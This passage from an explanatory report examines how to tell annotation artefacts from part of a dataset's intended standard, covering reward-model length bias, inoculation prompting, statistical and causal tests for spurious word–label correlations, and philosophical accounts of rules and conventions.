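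Length regression, a published method, can reduce length bias across a whole dataset yet increase it among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval answers. But a reward model used in training has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the accuracy of one model's highest-scoring solutions fell by 3.6 points.

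### What thirty papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and concluded that none reports enough evidence to establish a clean success. For five of them, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though in two cases the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method. One of those two is the probe method, which Lamparth and Fein had developed together and which still improved answers for four of the five reward models. Another 12 works tested the language model after optimisation and found better answers, but didn't report enough about what else had changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure answer quality after optimisation, and none of the 30 measured confidence at that stage.

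This doesn't mean that the corrections failed. Many may have worked, but a developer can't tell from the published results whether another bias took the place of the old one. Lamparth and colleagues ask for several further kinds of evidence:

- **Answers after optimisation.** Developers should use the corrected reward model to train a language model, or at least to pick the best of several answers, and repeat this with at least two starting models from different families.
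- **Other features.** Alongside correctness, they should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, including those the correction didn't target.
- **The spread of the rewards.** Developers should report this before and after the correction, since the scale of the rewards affects training even when the ranking of answers stays the same.
- **Weaker corrections.** If answers get worse, developers should try removing only part of the feature. If that improves the answers, the full correction was too strong. If no amount helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

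Even a paper that did all this could rule out substitution only for the features it measured. The length-penalty experiment used one starting model and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how common it is.

### Naming the cue in the training prompt

Developers can also leave the data and the reward alone and change the instructions given with the training examples. In inoculation prompting, they explicitly request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and omit that request when people use the model. For the toy dataset, they might tell the model to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "not".

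A model that can already follow the instruction gives most of the recorded labels a high probability from the start, so its loss is already low and training should change it little. Without the instruction, the model could reach the same low loss only by changing how it treats "not" in general, or by learning the intended rule. But the instruction can also remove the training pressure to learn the intended rule. In the original toy dataset, following the instruction gives the right label on all twenty pairs, so the conflict rule accounts for no additional labels. The method should work better when the data contain exceptions for which following the instruction gives the wrong label.

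Two experiments from earlier sections are relevant, though neither tested a remedy for an annotation artefact. Zhao, Wu and colleagues' goblin experiments suggest that a habit can stay confined to the prompt under which a model learned it, but the habit spread much further when that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

Gao, Zhang and colleagues' number puzzles come closer, because the training items named one of two rules that both gave the right answer. Naming the rule based on the first number made the model use it less on test items without the instruction, which is the aim of inoculation, but naming the rule based on the second number made the model use it more. In both cases the model ended up using the two rules about equally, so naming a rule seems to have weakened the model's existing preference for the first number without reliably suppressing the named rule.

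## How to tell an artefact from part of the standard

All of these remedies require somebody to decide which features of the data are unwanted. The word "nobody" in SNLI's contradictions is an easy case. The word "animal" in its entailments is harder, because a sentence about an animal can follow from one about a dog. Calling a regularity an artefact assumes a standard that it isn't part of, and people can disagree about what the standard includes. Researchers in language processing have proposed statistical and causal tests for artefacts. Philosophers' work on rules and conventions suggests also asking why people maintain a regularity.

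### No information from single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose the strictest criterion in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should carry any information about the label in a language-understanding task, because context can reverse or cancel what the word contributes. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. For example, "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, since the writer may be sarcastic or may say the film was far from amazing.

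With three equally common labels, each label should therefore account for a third of a word's occurrences. Gardner and colleagues test this with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences under a given label and p₀ is the expected share. Suppose that a word occurs in 900 SNLI hypotheses and that half of them are contradictions. The bottom of the fraction is √(⅓ × ⅔ / 900), or 0.0157, so z is (0.5 − 0.333) / 0.0157, about 10.6. Because they tested some 28,000 words at once, a few would look unusual by chance, and they raised the threshold to allow for this, to a z of about 5. The word is well above it. If it had occurred in only 36 hypotheses, again half of them contradictions, z would be 2.1 and the word would pass.

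Unlike PMI, this test also picks out very common words that lean slightly toward one label. A word that occurs 90,000 times exceeds the threshold if one label accounts for 34.2% of its occurrences. The words with the highest z for "neutral" in SNLI were "for" and "to", which fits the annotators' habit of adding a purpose.

Gardner and colleagues also explain why such correlations are hard to avoid. They imagine a writer who thinks of balanced examples, but who discards any negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and thinks of another example. The share of "amazing" examples that are positive is then 1 / (2 − r), which is 50% when r is 0 and 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more examples from the same writer makes the correlation easier to detect but doesn't change the share.

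Models do pick up these correlations. The researchers gave a model trained on SNLI only a single word at a time. On average, it gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was among the 50 most strongly associated with that label than when it was among the 50 least associated with it. But a person given only one word might guess the same way, so this doesn't show what the model does with whole sentences.

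A significant z shows that a word is informative, but not that it is informative for a bad reason. Gardner and colleagues encounter this problem when they apply the test to a grammar task, deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. The combination of "have" and "of" almost always has the same answer, and they concede in a footnote that this isn't an artefact, because English hardly allows any other answer.

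They also accept that a system meant only to sort film reviews would benefit from using the word "amazing". The word is a distraction only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses opinions. So this criterion looks purely statistical, but applying it requires first deciding what the dataset is for.

### What full balancing would remove

If all single-word correlations are spurious, the obvious remedy is to balance the data until none remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this removes both too little and too much. They illustrate the first problem with four phrases:

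- "very good", positive;
- "very bad", negative;
- "not good", negative;
- "not bad", positive.

Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' criterion. A model can still memorise pairs of words and call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent that, a researcher would have to balance pairs too, for instance by adding "very good" with a negative label, but that would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes any connection between text and label.

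Somewhere between these extremes there might be a dataset without spurious correlations that still teaches the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that researchers should want it. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that people are happy when they receive a gift. A dataset with as many disappointed recipients as happy ones would keep a model from learning this default. Schwartz and Stanovsky admit that defaults sometimes mislead, and they would often prefer a model to abstain. One model they tried labelled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence.

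Gardner and colleagues mainly care whether a machine can combine words into meanings, while Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to keep useful knowledge. A researcher could accept both arguments by balancing the test set and leaving the training data richer, but that wouldn't help them decide what counts as an artefact. Schwartz and Stanovsky treat the link between "cat" and contradiction as an artefact, and the link between having gifts and being happy as knowledge, but a researcher can't tell the two apart from a correlation coefficient.

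### Changing a word and asking whether the label should change

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes artefacts from parts of the standard by whether they have a causal effect on the label. In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise. But in the sentence "The pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" usually reverses it.

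A word can help predict the label even if changing the word shouldn't change the label. Suppose 40% of reviews praise pizza, 10% criticise pizza, 10% praise sushi and 40% criticise sushi. Then 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. Among people with different tastes the correlation could reverse, while "delicious" would still mean much the same. A word can also affect the label without predicting it by itself. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's four phrases, no single word predicts the label, yet swapping "very" for "not" reverses it every time. Eisenstein concludes that efforts to remove artefacts should focus on features that predict the label even though changing them shouldn't affect it.

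This works well for "pizza" but badly for negation, the best-known artefact. In the toy dataset, deleting "not" from "The man is not holding an instrument" turns a contradiction into an entailment, so the label isn't invariant to "not". Eisenstein acknowledges that neither of his two properties singles out negation as suspicious, and that doing so needs some further justification.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, refine the causal test to deal with such words. They define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

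- **necessity**, the chance that an example with both the feature and the label would lose the label if something else replaced the feature;
- **sufficiency**, the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if somebody added the feature.

A film director's name scores low on both for the sentiment of a review, and a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity for contradiction and, in their view, low on sufficiency. A model has to use it, and goes wrong only if it treats the word as enough. (In SNLI its sufficiency may not be so low, since adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually does produce a contradiction. Adding it to a neutral one usually doesn't.)

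The correlation between "not" and contradiction comes from both the word's meaning and crowdworkers' inclination to negate the premise. It is therefore misleading to ask whether "not" is an artefact, because the word is part of the standard and only its inflated frequency under one label is an artefact.

This makes conflict tests harder to interpret. A tester can't find out whether a model treats "not" as sufficient by deleting it, because the right answer changes too. The tester has to keep the cue and change the rest of the sentence, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared items from HANS and from MultiNLI's development data on which word overlap is misleading. BERT got 12.9% of the HANS items right and 82.5% of the MultiNLI items, and a large version of RoBERTa got 56.2% and 93.6%. They attribute the gap to constructions common in HANS and rare in MultiNLI,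 such as passives. Part of the gap may come from the negated premises that McCoy and colleagues counted in MultiNLI, which give a model a second cue.

The causal approach assumes that somebody already knows which changes shouldn't matter. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests as changing a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label. Hardly anyone would dispute that belief about a director's name, but many people would dispute it about the layout of an answer.

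### Why examples don't fix the rule

A well-known argument in philosophy suggests that correct examples, however many there are, do not settle what the standard is. Saul Kripke presented it in 1982 as his reading of the later Wittgenstein, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out in detail.

Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", where

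x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

On that reading the correct answer is 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both rules. Kripke's sceptic does not dispute the person's memory or arithmetic, but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. That fact would also have to show why they ought to answer 125, and a record of their past answers only describes what they did. The sceptic concludes that no fact meets both demands. In the solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, other speakers may say that someone means addition if the person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases.

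Philosophers still dispute the argument, and Wright (1984) doubts that Kripke interprets Wittgenstein correctly. For datasets, we need only the much weaker claim that a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. In the toy dataset, a single contradiction without "not" eliminates the rule about that word, but infinitely many others remain, such as "the sentences conflict, unless one of them mentions a giraffe".

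No annotator would consider the giraffe rule, because people largely share a sense of which patterns to carry forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises a related point by Robert Sugden about how groups settle on a common practice. People can learn from one another's past behaviour only if they already agree on which regularities to extend to new cases. A model in training may not extend the same regularities as the people who wrote its data. A rule about the word "not" can be the easiest thing for a network to learn, even though it would seem silly to a person who understood the exercise.

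Instructions help by stating the rule in words. SNLI's annotators had to write something "definitely false", and the sample, about pets on a couch, contained no negation, so they had little reason to conclude that contradictions need one. Kripke's sceptic would object that "definitely false" can itself be interpreted in different ways. In practice, the words rule out most silly interpretations but leave borderline cases open, such as whether "A man is playing a guitar" makes it definitely true that the man is a musician.

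The task's purpose can settle some of these cases. If the data will train a system that checks claims against evidence, "musician" goes beyond the evidence. If the same data will train a search engine for photos, a looser standard may be better. A classifier trained only on sentences and labels has no information about the instructions or the purpose unless it has learned about similar tasks beforehand.

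Agreement among annotators, which resembles Kripke's appeal to the community, is a good check on individual labels. But it can't reveal artefacts like those in SNLI, because the labels there were correct. In preference data, agreement can even hide an artefact if all the annotators like the same irrelevant feature.

### Conventions, precedents and side effects

Much of what annotators do is arbitrary in the sense that they could have done it differently. That alone doesn't make it an artefact, as the philosophy of convention helps to show. The most influential account is in David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from it, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if these conditions hold and are common knowledge in the group:

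1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that all but one at least do.
5. Everyone would equally prefer that all conform to some incompatible alternative, provided that all but one at least did.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example. Each driver wants to do it because the others do, and driving on the left would work just as well.

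SNLI's annotators followed something close to a Lewis convention by assuming that both sentences described the same photo. If they had assumed that the sentences might describe different photos, pairs like the one about the sinking boats would have been neutral. Either rule works if everyone uses it, but mixing them would make the labels inconsistent. The same-photo rule is arbitrary and isn't part of ordinary English, but it clearly belongs to the standard. *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions* (Smit, 2016) defines conventions as rules that promote a goal by coordinating behaviour, which describes the same-photo rule well.

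Writing "nobody" in contradictions doesn't fit Lewis's definition of a convention, because each annotator worked alone and had nothing to gain from others using the word. The habit was common, but that doesn't make it a convention, just as eating and sleeping aren't conventions even though everyone does them.

Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis's account of convention requires too much conformity. A social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner even though few members still do, because a convention concerns what people should do. Lewis replies that conventions tend to become norms because people expect and prefer conformity, but Gilbert thinks the "should" is essential to a convention. Similarly, the Wizard of Wikipedia instructions told annotators to avoid parroting the source, and that rule would have been part of the standard even if most of them had ignored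 it. How often annotators do something is therefore weak evidence about whether they were supposed to do it.

In *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998), Ruth Millikan proposes that conventions are patterns that people reproduce partly because of precedent, and not just because the patterns work better than alternatives. Her account requires neither regularity nor rational calculation. A later instance reproduces an earlier one if it would have differed correspondingly had the earlier one been different. People also learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but that isn't a convention, because they keep doing it for its results. A group that had never heard of the trick might well discover it.

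Her distinction helps sort the regularities in annotators' work. The students in Parmar and colleagues' experiment asked for names four times as often when the instructions contained sample questions that did so, which looks like reproduction from precedent. The use of "sleeping" in contradictions seems less like reproduction from precedent, since many annotators apparently thought of it independently.

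The word did, however, help annotators finish an item quickly. This suggests a criterion that draws on both Lewis and Millikan, though neither proposed it for datasets. A regularity belongs to the standard if people keep it up because it helps them give correct or good answers for the task's purpose, and it is an artefact if it persists for some other reason, such as saving effort or copying a sample. One way to tell is to change the working conditions but keep the purpose the same. When Han and colleagues made annotators use unlikely words, most could still write correct hypotheses, although it took them longer, so the usual words weren't necessary. Another way is to look at text from other sources. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

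The criterion has its own weaknesses. Dataset makers seldom record why annotators did what they did, and the annotators may not know. An annotator may also have more than one motive, since a short, general sentence is both quick to write and a good entailment. And a habit that began for a poor reason can turn out to be useful, so its origin can be grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that it is an artefact.

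An individual annotator's habits need the same scrutiny. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a single person can have conventions that coordinate their past and future selves. An annotator who settles on three or four as the meaning of "a few" makes their labels more consistent, while one who always invents the same kind of wrong answer only saves time.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis is "An animal is outdoors". "Animal" is much more common in entailed hypotheses than in others, so it is an artefact under Gardner and colleagues' criterion. But a model still needs to take the word into account, because replacing it with "elephant" would change the label. The standard includes the relation between the two sentences, that dogs are animals, but not the tendency of vague words to appear in entailments, which arose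 because annotators were looking for a safe sentence. A conflict test can separate the two by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise to "A woman is reading in a library". A model that has learned the relation will no longer answer "entailment".

A numbered list helps in a recipe because a cook has to find the next step while cooking. If an editor runs the steps together into a paragraph, the answer gets worse even though the words are the same. The same edit might improve a two-sentence reply about why the sky is blue. The causal test therefore gives different results for different questions, and it can't settle whether lists in general are an artefact. A reward model that scores lists higher for recipes may be following the standard, but one that does so for every question has extended the standard too far. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong human preference for structured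 answers, but their figure is an average over many kinds of question, so it doesn't show for which questions that preference is part of the standard.

Length is awkward for a different reason, which is that hardly any edit changes only the length of an answer. Take three answers to "How long should I boil an egg?":

- "Seven minutes."
- "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one."
- "Seven minutes. Eggs are a popular food all over the world, and people have enjoyed them at breakfast for centuries."

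Most people would prefer the second answer to the first because of what it adds, as Hu and colleagues' work on information would predict. A bias towards length would produce the same preference, so only the third answer, which is the longest but adds nothing useful, can distinguish that bias from the standard. If a reward model scores the third answer above the second, it is responding to length or something equally irrelevant.

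The z-test detects almost none of the question forms that annotators took from the instructions, because a phrase such as "How long did" doesn't favour any particular answer. The causal test works for some of them. Rephrasing "How long did Jack play basketball?" as "What was the duration of Jack's basketball game?" shouldn't change the answer, so a model that can handle only the first form has learned too narrow a task. The causal test doesn't work for Quoref's questions about names, because replacing one with a question about where a character was born changes the correct answer.

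The history of those questions is clearer, but it seems to support both readings, artefact and standard. The researchers wrote the samples themselves and used them to help explain what they wanted. A useful test is whether they would have rejected a good question of another form. They probably wouldn't have, since other questions can test coreference just as well. The samples showed one acceptable kind of question, and their wording was incidental. If the researchers had set out to collect only questions about names, the same pattern in the same data would have been part of the standard.

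### Whose standard counts

This report defines an annotation artefact as a regularity that the dataset's makers didn't intend. The definition suits a benchmark such as SNLI, whose makers wrote their purpose into the instructions and published the data as a test of a particular ability. But makers don't foresee every case, and other people reuse their data. Someone who uses film reviews collected for the study of language to sort reviews for a cinema has no reason to treat the link between "amazing" and positive reviews as a flaw.

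Wizard of Wikipedia shows that whether a sentence counts as an error can depend on how the data is used. "I absolutely love to surf" met the standard of the dataset's makers but was an error under Dziri and colleagues' stricter one. For the eventual users, the more basic problem is that a chatbot has never surfed, so the sentence was a bad example for a model to copy even though the annotator did nothing wrong by writing it.

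The makers of preference data often have no detailed standard of their own. They ask which answer is better because they want to learn what people value. If visitors to a site such as Arena or compar:IA like lists, that preference is part of what the makers set out to measure. But it can still be a mistake by the visitors' own standards. For example, someone might vote for the tidier of two answers after a glance, but would have chosen the other after reading both. Asking the same people to judge again with more time, or with the formatting removed, would help separate such votes from considered ones.

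Hired annotators have less authority to set the standard, because they usually judge on behalf of somebody else. A crowdworker comparing two recipes doesn't have to cook from either. If a model is meant to serve its users, and their choices differ from the annotators', the users' judgement has the better claim to be the standard. But users also disagree with each other, so there may be several standards. For example, a beginner and an expert can reasonably want answers of different lengths to the same question.

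Sometimes the reason to treat a pattern as an artefact is moral. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend most default assumptions as useful knowledge but make an exception for social bias. Text often links professions with gender or race, and a model could use those links to fill gaps, just as it assumes that people with gifts are happy. Schwartz and Stanovsky hold that developers have good reason to discourage this because it can do harm, for instance in automated loan decisions. That reason would apply even if the correlation were accurate, every annotator shared it and the dataset's makers had never thought to exclude it.
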